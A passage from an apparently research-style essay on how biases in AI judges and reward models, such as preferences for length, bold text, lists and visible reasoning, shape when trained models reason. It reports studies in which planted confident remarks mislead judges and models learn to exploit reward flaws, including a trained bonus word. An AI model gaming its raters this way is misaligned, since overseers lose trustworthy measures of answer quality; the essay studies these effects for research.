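The researchers also planted fabricated arguments for the worse answer, this time after both answers. In the later version, they randomised the order of the answers. Brief remarks such as "Most experts agree B is correct" did the most damage. In the earlier version, they reduced average accuracy on the preference datasets from 68% to 42%. Longer arguments with several steps did less damage, as did arguments written to look like reconsideration.

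That pattern is hard to explain as a bias toward the appearance of reasoning, because the remark about experts contains almost no reasoning. The judges may have deferred to a confident statement about which answer was right. Since the remark appeared outside both answers, a judge could also have taken it as information from whoever wrote the prompt.

### The same answers with and without reasoning

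A cleaner test shows judges the reasoning that actually led to an answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) ran this test on ten AI judges. A model reasoned about a question and answered it, and each judge then saw the answer either alone or with the reasoning. The judge replied "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. The pass rate is the share of answers judged "certain".

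The answer stays fixed, as in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, so any change in the pass rate must come from what the judge was shown.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, correctly answered 23.2% of one set of 500 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions with short answers. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, it passed 57.8% of them without the reasoning and 88.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 43.0% without the reasoning and 18.8% with it.

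The paper's figures also make it possible to work out how often each judge passed wrong answers and right ones:

| Judge | Wrong answers passed: answer only | Wrong answers passed: with reasoning | Right answers passed: answer only | Right answers passed: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% | 57% | 75% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
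| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

Qwen3-8B became much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. It had passed half of the wrong answers before, and now it passed nearly all of them. One question asked who the girl in the video for Green Day's "21 Guns" was. The reasoning placed the song on the wrong album, then gave a plausible story about a fan and arrived at the wrong name. Each step followed well enough from the one before, so a judge that can't detect the album error has no basis for rejecting the answer.

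A more knowledgeable judge can find the false step, and reasoning gives it more steps to check. Reasoning can also show uncertainty that the answer alone does not. When Qwen3-8B was asked when Toyota first came to the United States, its reasoning mentioned 1957, the correct year, before the model settled on 1958. A judge that saw only "1958" would have had to recall the correct year without that hint.

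This explanation fits DeepSeek-V3.1 well, since it stopped passing many wrong answers and fewer right ones. It fits Claude only partly. Claude's verdicts were correct more often with the reasoning (84.0%, up from 75.8%), but most of the answers were wrong, so a judge could improve on this measure just by passing fewer answers. Claude also stopped passing many right answers, and the gap between its pass rates for right and wrong answers shrank from 62 percentage points to 48.

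On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4o was likewise stricter when it saw the reasoning, passing 28.2% of answers compared with 36.6% without it, but its agreement with the truth barely changed. Some of what looks like careful use of reasoning by strong judges may be a general tendency to reject answers that come with it.

Tu and colleagues classified judges as strong or weak by their size and by how well they answered questions themselves. Ranking the judges by how well they graded answers without seeing the reasoning would sometimes have given a different order. On Natural Questions, GLM-4-Z1-32B matched the ground truth more often than any other judge when it saw only the answers, but it accepted about three times as many wrong answers once it also saw the reasoning. A developer who tested judges only on answers without reasoning could therefore choose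 one that reasoning would mislead.

The weak judges' results on maths were misleadingly good. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's agreement with the truth rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it saw the reasoning, but 94% of the answers were correct and it accepted 99% of them. On a harder set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, seeing the reasoning lowered its agreement from 67.9% to 57.9%, and GPT-4o's from 95.7% to 90.0%.

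### When strong judges are misled

The strong judges did much worse when the reasoning came from a stronger model. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 46.4% of the Natural Questions set correctly. When the judges saw DeepSeek's wrong answers without the reasoning, GPT-4o accepted 17% of them and Claude accepted 12%. With the reasoning, they accepted 87% and 63%. Both judges could reject most of these answers without the reasoning, so the reasoning, and not just the difficulty of the questions, led them to accept wrong answers.

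Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning is plausible and well organised even when its answer is wrong. If so, whether a judge spots mistakes depends on how strong it is compared with the model whose reasoning it reads. Claude could spot an 8-billion-parameter model's mistakes but not most of DeepSeek's.

They also altered the reasoning to see what the judges were responding to. On a Natural Questions set where 44.8% of the answers were right, they inserted four true but irrelevant sentences at the start of the reasoning, such as the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. Qwen3-8B's pass rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0%, GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%. The same sentences usually did less damage at the end. Making all four sentences false lowered Qwen3-8B's pass rate further, to 47.6%, but raised GPT-4o's slightly, to 23.4%.

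The answers hadn't changed, so DeepSeek-V3.1 was now rejecting nearly all of the correct ones. That may have been sensible, since a model that starts discussing the Earth's orbit partway through its reasoning could be malfunctioning. But it means even a strong judge can assess an answer largely by whether the reasoning flows.

The experiment also helps separate reasoning-appearance bias from length bias. The extra sentences made the reasoning longer, but the judges passed it less often. If they had been rewarding length alone, the pass rates should have gone up.

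### Judges that reason before deciding

The judges in these experiments had to give their verdicts without reasoning first. A judge that could reason first might check the claims and ignore the padding. The first paper by Wang and colleagues provides some evidence for this. It includes two reasoning models and closely related models that do not reason first.

In one test, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about going hiking at the weekend, to the better of two answers. On one preference dataset, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 70% to 40%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 68% to 56%. Llama 3.3 fell from 80% to 60%, and a reasoning model derived from it fell from 78% to 74%. On both this dataset and a second one, the judges that reasoned first were less affected by the added sentence.

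This suggests that they would also be less influenced by length, because they seem better at ignoring text that adds nothing. But the test is indirect, because the stray sentence made the answer less attractive to the judges, whereas length bias would make it more attractive. A judge might ignore a remark about hiking and still score an answer higher for three extra paragraphs that stay on topic.

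In another test, the judges were falsely told that most people preferred the worse answer. DeepSeek-R1 lost less accuracy than DeepSeek-V3 on all four preference datasets. But GPT-4o, which does not reason before judging, lost less than either, so model family made a bigger difference than reasoning did.

The same kind of judge resists irrelevant sentences but is swayed by "let me think", and the judges' written reasoning may explain why. Wang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, repeated planted arguments in their own reasoning, sometimes almost word for word. A planted argument may be harder to recognise as foreign than a remark about hiking because it looks much like what the judge was about to write.

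Warning the judges helped only in some cases. On chemistry questions, prompts that told them to watch for bias or check their reasoning raised accuracy by up to 10 points. On a preference dataset, the prompts did little, and asking judges to reflect sometimes lowered the reasoning models' accuracy by as much as 8 points. This is a problem for preference training, which developers use mostly for tasks without an answer key.

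### What each rater would reward

The judges' verdicts indicate what a model would gain by showing its reasoning, although none of these experiments trained a model on them. Suppose a developer rewarded a model whenever Qwen3-8B accepted its answer to a question like those in Natural Questions. Showing the reasoning would raise the chance of a reward from 84% to 96% when the answer was right, and from 50% to 86% when it was wrong. The model would learn to show its reasoning, and would gain the most from doing so on questions it could not answer.

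With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the same reasoning would lower the chance of a reward whether the answer was right or wrong, so the model would be rewarded more often for answering these questions directly. The two raters would push it towards opposite habits, even though the answers, and therefore the reasoning gain, would be identical.

A reward model might have yet another set of preferences. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured lists, as people do, and favoured jargon much more than people do. Their experiment did not show whether those models also overvalued visible reasoning.

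The incentive to show reasoning can also change during training, even if the judge stays the same. A judge that catches the errors in a weak model's reasoning may miss them as the model improves, just as Claude caught most of Qwen3-8B's errors but missed most of DeepSeek-V3.1's. Showing reasoning could therefore hurt the model's score at first and help it later.

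## How could a biased reward produce what looks like a decision about when to reason?

A rater who prefers longer answers equally on every prompt can still produce a model that reasons on some prompts and not on others. Reasoning might add a long paragraph to the answer to a word problem, but only a sentence to an answer about the capital of France. A model rewarded for length gains more by reasoning on the word problem, so it will learn to reason more often on such problems.

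### The odds of reasoning after training

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, give the policy that best trades off average reward against the KL penalty, whose strength is β:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \times \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Training multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The result holds for DPO as well as reinforcement learning.

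GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this formula to compare two responses to the same prompt. $Z(x)$ cancels, so the log of their probability ratio is its starting value plus the difference in reward divided by β. The same method works for two groups of responses, those that reason and those that answer directly:

1. Add up the trained probabilities of all the responses that reason. The total is the starting probability of reasoning, times the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the starting model's reasoned responses, divided by $Z(x)$.
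2. Do the same for the direct responses.
3. Divide one total by the other, which removes $Z(x)$.

The result is

$$\frac{P^*(\text{reason})}{P^*(\text{direct})} = \frac{P_0(\text{reason})}{P_0(\text{direct})} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{D}{\beta}\right)$$

where $P_0$ is the probability before preference training and $P^*$ the probability after it. $D$ is the reward advantage of reasoning on this prompt:

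$$D = V_{\text{reason}} - V_{\text{direct}}, \qquad V_m = \beta \log\, \mathbb{E}_{m}\!\left[\exp(r/\beta)\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}_m$ is the average over responses that the starting model writes in mode $m$. *Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of quantity a soft value. The soft value is close to the average reward when β is large and to the highest available reward when β is very small. The paper also derives the result token by token, so it applies to a single opening token that commits the model to reasoning or to answering directly.

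The soft value can differ a lot from the average. Suppose half of a model's reasoned responses score 0 and half score 2, while every direct response scores 1. Both modes average 1, but with β = 0.5 the soft value of reasoning is about 1.66. A model that reasoned 20% of the time before training would reason 48% of the time afterward, because training can concentrate on the reasoned responses that score well.

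The reward influences whether a model reasons or answers directly only through the difference in reward between the two modes. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward for every response to a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. So a reward model that gives high scores to everything written about maths does not, for that reason alone, encourage reasoning about maths.

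### What the advantage consists of

Suppose a rater's score is the sum of four parts, one for the quality of the answer and one each for its length, its formatting and how much it looks like reasoning. The advantage of reasoning then splits in the same way:

$$D = D_{\text{gain}} + D_{\text{length}} + D_{\text{format}} + D_{\text{look}}$$

$D_{\text{gain}}$ is the reasoning gain, converted into reward points. $D_{\text{length}}$ is the rater's bonus for each extra word times the number of words that reasoning adds on this prompt. The other two terms are defined similarly, for structure and for the appearance of working. The split is exact if the four parts are constant or vary independently within each mode. If longer responses are also more often correct, part of the advantage comes from length and correctness jointly, and there is no single right way to divide it.

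The terms can be negative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer of Qwen3-8B's answers when it was also given the reasoning behind them, so $D_{\text{look}}$ would probably have been negative on those questions with Claude as the rater.

Each explanation of a model's reasoning policy attributes variation to a different part of this formula. Under the learned-policy explanation, $D$ varies from prompt to prompt mainly because the gain varies. Under the rater-bias explanation, it varies mainly because of the other three terms. Under the imitation explanation, $D$ is much the same for every prompt, and the differences between prompts were already in the starting odds.

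### A worked example

In this example, the starting model reasons 20% of the time on every prompt, so its odds of reasoning are 0.25, and β is 0.5. On a maths problem, reasoning brings a gain of 1.0 reward points and a length premium of another 1.0. On a trivia question, the gain is 0, but reasoning makes the answer a little longer, which earns a premium of 0.2.

If the reward covers only the gain, the odds on the maths problem rise by a factor of exp(1.0/0.5), or about 7.4, from 0.25 to 1.85, which is a probability of 65%. The trivia question stays at 20%. If the reward covers only length, the maths problem again reaches 65%, and the trivia question rises to 27%.

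Someone who saw only these two prompts would conclude in either case that the model reasons on hard questions and mostly leaves easy ones alone. But the second model has had no reward for being right. To distinguish the two, we need prompts on which length and gain come apart:

| Prompt | Gain | Length premium | Reasons after reward for gain only | Reasons after reward for length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
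| Maths problem | 1.0 | 1.0 | 65% | 65% |
| Trivia question | 0 | 0.2 | 20% | 27% |
| Long but useless reasoning | 0 | 1.0 | 20% | 65% |
| Short but useful reasoning | 1.0 | 0.2 | 65% | 27% |

Prompts like the last two exist. Joining the last letters of a few words takes little written reasoning, yet ChatGPT did far better at it when told to think step by step. The same instruction made it less accurate on commonsense questions, where a model could easily write several paragraphs of reasoning.

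A real reward would usually contain both the gain and the length premium. With both, the model would reason on the maths problem 93% of the time, and nobody could tell from that figure how much each had contributed.

### When a length reward stops looking selective

The worked example depends on the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common value. At that setting, if two responses start out equally likely, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward one about 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If the example used this value, the length reward would lead the model to reason on virtually every maths problem and trivia question. The reward for gain would still leave the model reasoning on 20% of trivia questions.

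So a pure length reward does not always produce what looks like a decision about when to reason. Something also has to discourage reasoning on easy questions, such as a stronger penalty, or a rater who marks down long answers to simple questions, which would make $D$ negative on those questions.

Training could also end before the model reaches the end point that the formula describes. In the simplest reinforcement learning on two options, the log odds of reasoning initially rise at a rate proportional to $D$. With the length reward in the example, they would rise five times as fast on the maths problem as on the trivia question. A developer who stopped training partway would have a model that reasoned mainly on maths.

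An experiment by Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, gives an idea of how far a model can be from the behavior its reward favors partway through training. They added a bonus of half a standard deviation of reward to any response containing the word "absolutely". The listed KL coefficient of 0.001 is far too small to offset a bonus of that size. Even so, a model without hidden reasoning used the word in only 3% of its responses at step 40, 19% at step 70 and 95% at step 100.

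DPO often uses a larger β, but even then a mild preference can have a large effect. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the version of an answer that includes reasoning, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.4. With β = 0.1, the value Bhaskar and colleagues used for their DPO runs, the odds of reasoning rise about 58-fold. If all responses within each mode received the same reward, a model that initially reasoned 20% of the time would end up reasoning about 94% of the time.

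### Selection that was there from the start

If reasoning and answering directly earn the same reward on a prompt, the odds between them do not change, however small β is. GX-Chen and colleagues prove this for any two responses with equal rewards. So a model that learned from example answers to show its working on maths but not on geography would keep that habit.

A reward that treats all prompts alike can even make the inherited pattern more visible. Suppose a model reasons on 60% of maths problems and 5% of trivia questions after fine-tuning, and reasoning then earns an extra 0.5 points on both. With β = 0.5, the odds of reasoning rise by a factor of 2.7 on both, taking the model to 80% on maths and 13% on trivia. The gap widens from 55 percentage points to 68.

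Comparing log-odds before and after preference training avoids this mistake. If training has reached its optimum, the change in log-odds multiplied by β equals $D$. Here that product would be 0.5 for both kinds of prompt, which would show that the selection came from the starting model. If training stopped early, the changes don't give exact values for $D$, but they are still a better guide than the percentages.

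Research also suggests that the starting model matters. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) let base models write solutions to maths problems and compared each base model with a reasoning model trained from it. Where the two would have chosen different tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's internal activity to pick a behaviour, such as checking a result, and nudged the base model towards it. This closed about 76% of the performance gap on average when the reasoning model had been trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it had been trained to copy another model's reasoning.

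Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly taught models when to use behaviours they already had, while copying gave them new ones. That fits a formula in which training multiplies existing odds. But their "when" refers to which step to take partway through a chain of reasoning, not whether to reason at all. The result also doesn't identify what the reward favoured, since a reward for length would work by changing how often a model used its existing behaviours too.

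### What a model that had learned when to reason would do

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, work out when reward alone should lead a model to think before it acts. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards. They then add thought actions, which earn no reward and change nothing outside the agent, but can alter what it does next. Every step, including a thought, multiplies the value of later rewards by a discount factor γ below 1, so thinking always reduces the value of the rewards it delays.

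They prove that an improvement step in training selects a thought only if the agent would act better after it than without it. The agent should stop thinking when the improvement from another thought no longer makes up for the delay. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a model would answer a question correctly 50% of the time immediately, 70% after one thought, 80% after two and 82% after three. The first thought is worthwhile because 0.9 × 70% is 63%, which is more than 50%. The second is too, because 0.9 × 80% is 72%, which is more than 70%. The third is not, because 0.9 × 82% is about 74%, which is less than 80%, so the model should answer after two.

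A second, less intuitive result is that the best possible policy never thinks, because an agent that already knows the right action only loses time by thinking. In one example, an agent has to walk along a corridor to a goal but starts with the habit of walking the wrong way. It also has a second mental state, which contains the correct habit. After one round of improvement, it learns to switch to that state before walking. After ten rounds, it has learned to walk the right way directly, and it stops switching.

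Whether reasoning is worth learning depends on what a model can already do without it. A large model might immediately and correctly answer a problem that a small one should work through, so no single list of "hard questions" could be the right policy for both.

To check that language models can benefit from reasoning before they answer, Hanna and Corrado had 11 of them add five four-digit numbers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 5.1% of the sums right when it answered immediately and 96.1% when the prompt included the running totals, and every other model also improved. These improvements overstate what each model would gain from its own reasoning, because the researchers supplied the correct totals and left only the last addition to do.

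Preference training differs from this ideal in two ways. First, it usually includes no penalty for delay. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) sets the discount factor γ to 1 throughout its treatment of language models, and Cohen and colleagues also leave out discounting. Without a discount, another step of reasoning is worth taking for any improvement, however small, and only the KL penalty discourages useless reasoning. A developer who wants the model to stop has to make reasoning relatively less rewarding, as Kim and colleagues did by adding a small bonus for direct answers.

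The other difference is that visible reasoning can earn reward by itself, because a rater reads it. Hanna and Corrado define thoughts in a language model as output that does not affect how the response is scored, so visible reasoning is not a thought action, and their proof that thinking must improve the answer does not apply to it. If each extra step earned a fixed bonus and there was no penalty for delay, the model would get more reward by continuing even after its answer had stopped improving.

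### Hiding the reasoning from the rater

Hiding the reasoning removes the direct premium, the reward for the length, formatting and look of the reasoning itself. But the reasoning can still change the answer in ways that a biased rater likes, which leaves an indirect premium. In the formula, $D_{\text{length}}$ no longer includes the words in the reasoning, but it still includes any words that reasoning adds to the answer.

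*Thinking LLMs* (2024) trained a model to write a thought before each response, using a judge that scored only the response. In one example, the model was asked which breed of dog is smallest. Its thought contains a draft answer, which names the Chihuahua and gives its typical weight and height, followed by a plan to add context and "interesting facts". The final response has a heading, a remark about the breed's big personality, and about twice as many words as the draft.

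The extra text also introduced a mistake. The response gives the usual height as 6 to 9 inches, then describes 10 inches as exceptionally small. A judge biased toward length or headings might still have preferred the response to the draft. But the researchers' prompt had asked for a "comprehensive and detailed" response, so the model may have added the text because of that instruction rather than because of something it had learned from the judge.

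A model can use its thoughts to plan structure as well as content. The models trained by Bhaskar and colleagues also wrote hidden reasoning, and a reward model scored only their answers. Before that training, one model often used its thoughts to lay out sections and subsections and go through a checklist. Afterwards, it tended to list the constraints and subtopics first, then group them into themes. This planning can improve an essay, but it can also give a simple answer more structure than it needs.

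Hidden reasoning may also help a model find a flaw in the reward. When Bhaskar and colleagues added the bonus for "absolutely", the model that wrote thoughts used the word in 15% of responses at step 40 and 96% at step 70, compared with 3% and 19% for the model without thoughts. By the end of training, both used it about equally often. The reward model never scored the thoughts, so any advantage from them must have come through the answers.

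The premium for length was much less apparent in the same research. During reinforcement learning, answers grew by 170 words on average with hidden reasoning and 166 without. Bullet points increased by 3.1 per answer with hidden reasoning and 6.8 without. Self-praise, such as calling the response comprehensive, rose by about 22 percentage points with hidden reasoning and 11 without. That may be an indirect version of the premium for looking careful, since the answer mentions effort that the rater can't see. However, these figures don't measure $D$, because they compare each model with its own starting point rather than comparing one model's two modes on the same prompt.

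The indirect premium can also be negative, because a model that does its working in a thought can have less left to write in the answer. Before any training on thoughts, the model in *Thinking LLMs* wrote responses of about 2,880 characters when it answered directly, but only 1,300 to 1,720 after a thought, depending on the prompt. A rater who preferred longer responses would at first have discouraged this model from thinking.

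### Tests that could separate the explanations

One test is to replace the reward model with a reward for length alone and see whether the resulting model reasons on the same prompts. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) took up a closely related question after finding that PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, made responses much longer. A match in this test would show only that length could have produced the pattern. In the worked example, the maths problem reaches 65% with either reward. A model can also earn a length reward by padding its answers without reasoning more.

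A developer could instead keep the reward model but remove its bias. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, define a reward as unbiased by length if a response would get the same score at any length, with everything unrelated to length held fixed. They can't observe the same response at several lengths, so they sort responses into groups by length and penalise the reward model when its scores are distributed differently between groups. They acknowledge that passing this check is necessary but not sufficient for a reward to be unbiased. In principle, a reward model could overrate long answers about maths and underrate long answers to trivia, and the two errors could cancel within each group. The penalty may also remove credit that long answers deserve. If reasoning then became less common, this might be partly because the penalty had reduced $D_{\text{gain}}$ as well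 as $D_{\text{length}}$.

Hiding the reasoning removes the direct premium without altering the reward model, but the indirect premium remains. The comparison with a model that has no thought section is also imperfect, because that model can still reason in its answer. The starting model in *Thinking LLMs* worked through GSM8K problems unprompted, which the paper attributes to its earlier instruction training, and it wrote out some arithmetic even when told to give only the number. The models in both *Thinking LLMs* and the work of Bhaskar and colleagues were trained to write a thought on every prompt, so these experiments can test whether thinking helps overall, but the models had no opportunity to choose when to think.

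Rewarding correct answers and nothing else removes both premiums, but Hanna and Corrado point out that DeepSeek-R1's training also rewarded properly marked thinking sections. This test works only for questions whose answers a program can check, and Bhaskar and colleagues found that models trained to reason on maths did poorly at ordinary chat. Success would show that a model can learn when to reason from correctness rewards, but not that preference training taught it the same thing. A correctness reward also wouldn't discourage needless reasoning. If a model gets a trivia question right with or without reasoning, it receives the same reward either way, so its odds of reasoning don't change.

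The most direct test uses prompts like the last two in the worked example, where length and gain would lead to opposite choices. The researcher has to measure the gain for the particular model by making it answer each prompt with and without reasoning, but a model may do unusually badly when forced out of its usual mode. Generalisation is another problem, because the formula treats every prompt separately while a real model uses one set of weights for all of them. A model that has learned to reason on anything resembling maths may do so on a maths question where reasoning is useless, even if training rewarded only the gain.

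| Test | Learned-policy explanation | Rater-bias explanation | Imitation explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward length alone | Reasoning spreads to prompts where it adds text but no gain, so the original pattern changes | The original pattern largely returns | The pattern from fine-tuning remains, perhaps with longer answers |
| Use a debiased reward | Reasoning stays where it improves answers | Reasoning falls back towards its starting rate, most of all where it added a lot of text | Little changes |
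| Hide the reasoning | The model still learns to reason where that improves answers | The incentive to reason mostly disappears, except where thoughts make answers longer or better formatted | Thoughts appear where the fine-tuning examples had them |
| Reward correctness only | Much the same selective pattern develops on checkable questions | The pattern differs from the one preference training produced, with less growth in reasoning that adds only text | The starting pattern largely survives |
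| Use prompts where length and gain diverge | The model reasons when reasoning is short but useful, and not when it is long but useless | The model does the reverse | The model reasons on whatever resembles the worked examples it copied |

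## How much of what preference training changes can length and format explain?

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues came close to running the first of these tests in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning in three settings and asked how much of the improvement came from longer answers. In the WebGPT setting, people had chosen between long-form answers to questions. In Stack, the questions were technical questions from Stack Exchange sites, and the answer with more upvotes was treated as the preferred one. In RLCD, a model had been instructed to write one good and one bad response to each conversation, so the preferred response was set without anyone comparing the two.

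| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of reward gain left at similar lengths | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

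The correlations compare eight responses to the same prompt, so they don't arise from some prompts needing longer answers than others.

The researchers grouped responses by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared the average reward before and after training within each group to find how much of the gain did not depend on length. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within groups. The within-group figure is unreliable because the trained model's answers were so much longer that few groups contained answers from both models. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, 15% of the gain did not depend on length. Stack's share was higher, perhaps partly because its answers had nearly reached a length limit before training.

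These shares don't show that the extra text was worthless. An answer that gains a useful paragraph moves into a longer group, and the method then attributes its higher reward to length.

### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a score that depended only on length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length $L$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. For WebGPT, a 78-token answer scores 0.5 and a 156-token answer scores 1, whatever they contain. AI judges preferred models trained on this score to the starting models about as often as they preferred models trained on a learned reward to the starting models.

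Any bias the judges had toward longer answers can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. The model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Trained without the KL penalty, it averaged 167 tokens and won 53%. The researchers suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to reach the target by writing more descriptive text. A reward that ignores quality can therefore produce answers that judges prefer, and working through a problem is one way to make an answer longer.

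One of their examples, from training on the learned reward, looks like a model learning to reason. The WebGPT model was asked which mixture a strong magnet would separate. Before this training, it answered "paper cups and plastic cups", with no explanation. Afterwards, it chose iron nails and aluminium nails, explained why, and went through the other options. But it gave the answer before the explanation, so the explanation can't have helped it find the answer.

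The experiment shows that a length reward can reproduce most of the gain in win rate. Singhal and colleagues did not test whether it would also reproduce a reasoning policy, since they did not count how often their models reasoned or on which prompts. Their outputs were also at most 256 tokens, which left little room for extended reasoning.

The preference data was only mildly biased towards longer responses. Always choosing the longer response would have matched the labels 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. When the researchers tracked the reward models through training, they found that the models learned little from most pairs, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length.

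Balancing the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often had mixed results. On Stack, it removed the correlation between length and reward, and the model trained on the new reward wrote shorter answers (148 tokens) than the starting model and beat the standard version 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation barely fell, to 0.62. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, which suggests it had learned little besides length.

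### Lists and bold text

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test of format in *From Lists to Emojis*. They took responses that contained a list or bold text, removed the formatting, and asked raters to choose between the two versions. If we count a tie as half a win, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 75.8% of the time. For FsfairX, a widely used reward model, the figures were 95.5% for bold text and 68.5% for lists.

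People did not judge these pairs. The evidence about what people prefer comes from votes on Arena, where the researchers found that winning responses more often had bold text, lists and exclamation marks. Those responses may also have been better in other ways.

In one example, GPT-4 compared two correct answers to a question about the shadow of a 60-metre building when the sun is 22° above the horizon, and preferred the one with more careful notation. When the researchers put the other answer's headings and key terms in bold, GPT-4 preferred that one instead, although its working had not changed.

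A reward model acquired such a preference from very little data. The researchers removed every pair with lists or bold text from a preference dataset, then added back pairs in which the formatted version won. Without the additions, the reward model chose responses with lists 51% of the time. That rose to 71.5% when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%, or a few hundred pairs. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%. Ordinary preference data would probably produce the preference less efficiently, because the responses in a pair usually differ in many ways at once.

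Best-of-n selection can exploit these preferences even without further training. A model writes n responses, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a reward model biased towards both formats, trained on data containing 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs. As n grew, the share of selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

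Training had a larger effect. The researchers used the same kind of biased reward model on a different starting model that rarely wrote in bold:

| Model | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists | GSM8K accuracy | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 76.9% | 30.0% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 79.4% | 31.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 80.5% | 30.7% |
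| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 73.6% | 30.6% |

Both versions of DPO used the same number of prompts. In the three-round version, the model wrote new responses after each round for the reward model to label, so the model being trained had more chances to find what the reward model scored highly.

Formatting changed far more than accuracy on maths. But accuracy on GSM8K and MATH doesn't show whether the model began to reason on more kinds of prompt, since it probably wrote out its working on maths problems from the start. The figures for lists are also hard to interpret, because a reward for lists encourages both derivations in numbered steps and lists that involve no reasoning, such as packing tips, and Zhang and colleagues did not count them separately.

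The same training raised the three-round model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 10.2% to 33.1%. In this benchmark, GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of a reference model, and a regression estimates how often the model would win if the responses were equally long. The regression doesn't adjust for bold text or lists, which GPT-4 also favours, so some of the improvement may come from formatting. Most studies of length debiasing rely on this measure.

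### Subtracting the length curve

Another of the tests was to keep the reward model but remove its bias.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores without retraining the reward model:

1. Score a large set of responses and record the length of each.
2. For each length, estimate the average score of responses of about that length. The method fits a line through nearby points, giving the nearest ones the most weight.
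3. Subtract that average from each response's score.

Suppose responses of about 1,000 characters score 2.0 on average and responses of about 2,000 characters score 3.0. A short response that scores 2.5 would lose to a long one that scores 3.2. Subtracting the average for each length leaves 0.5 and 0.2, so the short response wins.

The method assumes that responses of different lengths are equally good on average. If worked solutions are longer and more often correct, subtracting the curve also removes credit they deserve.

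Correcting the scores of 33 reward models reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. The researchers also used corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO, which raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for a Llama model and about 7 for a Gemma model, compared with uncorrected scores. Training with one uncorrected reward model had lowered Gemma's average on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following from 63.7 to 55.3, and the correction recovered part of that loss. At least some of what Gemma learned from the uncorrected reward was therefore harmful, although an average over eight tests is weak evidence about when the model reasons.

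A reward can pass the correlation check and still depend on length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) later re-tested the correction on five reward models. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses pooled together. But training depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter responses after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On GSM8K problems, all five favoured longer solutions after the correction, and the same four did so more strongly than before.

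A reward with both tendencies would teach a model to write at length on maths and briefly elsewhere, which would look like deciding when to reason. The re-test does not show this happening, because it used best-of-n selection instead of training a model. Some of the preference for longer maths solutions may also be justified. Correcting one of the reward models lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 3.6 points.

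### The shape of the bias

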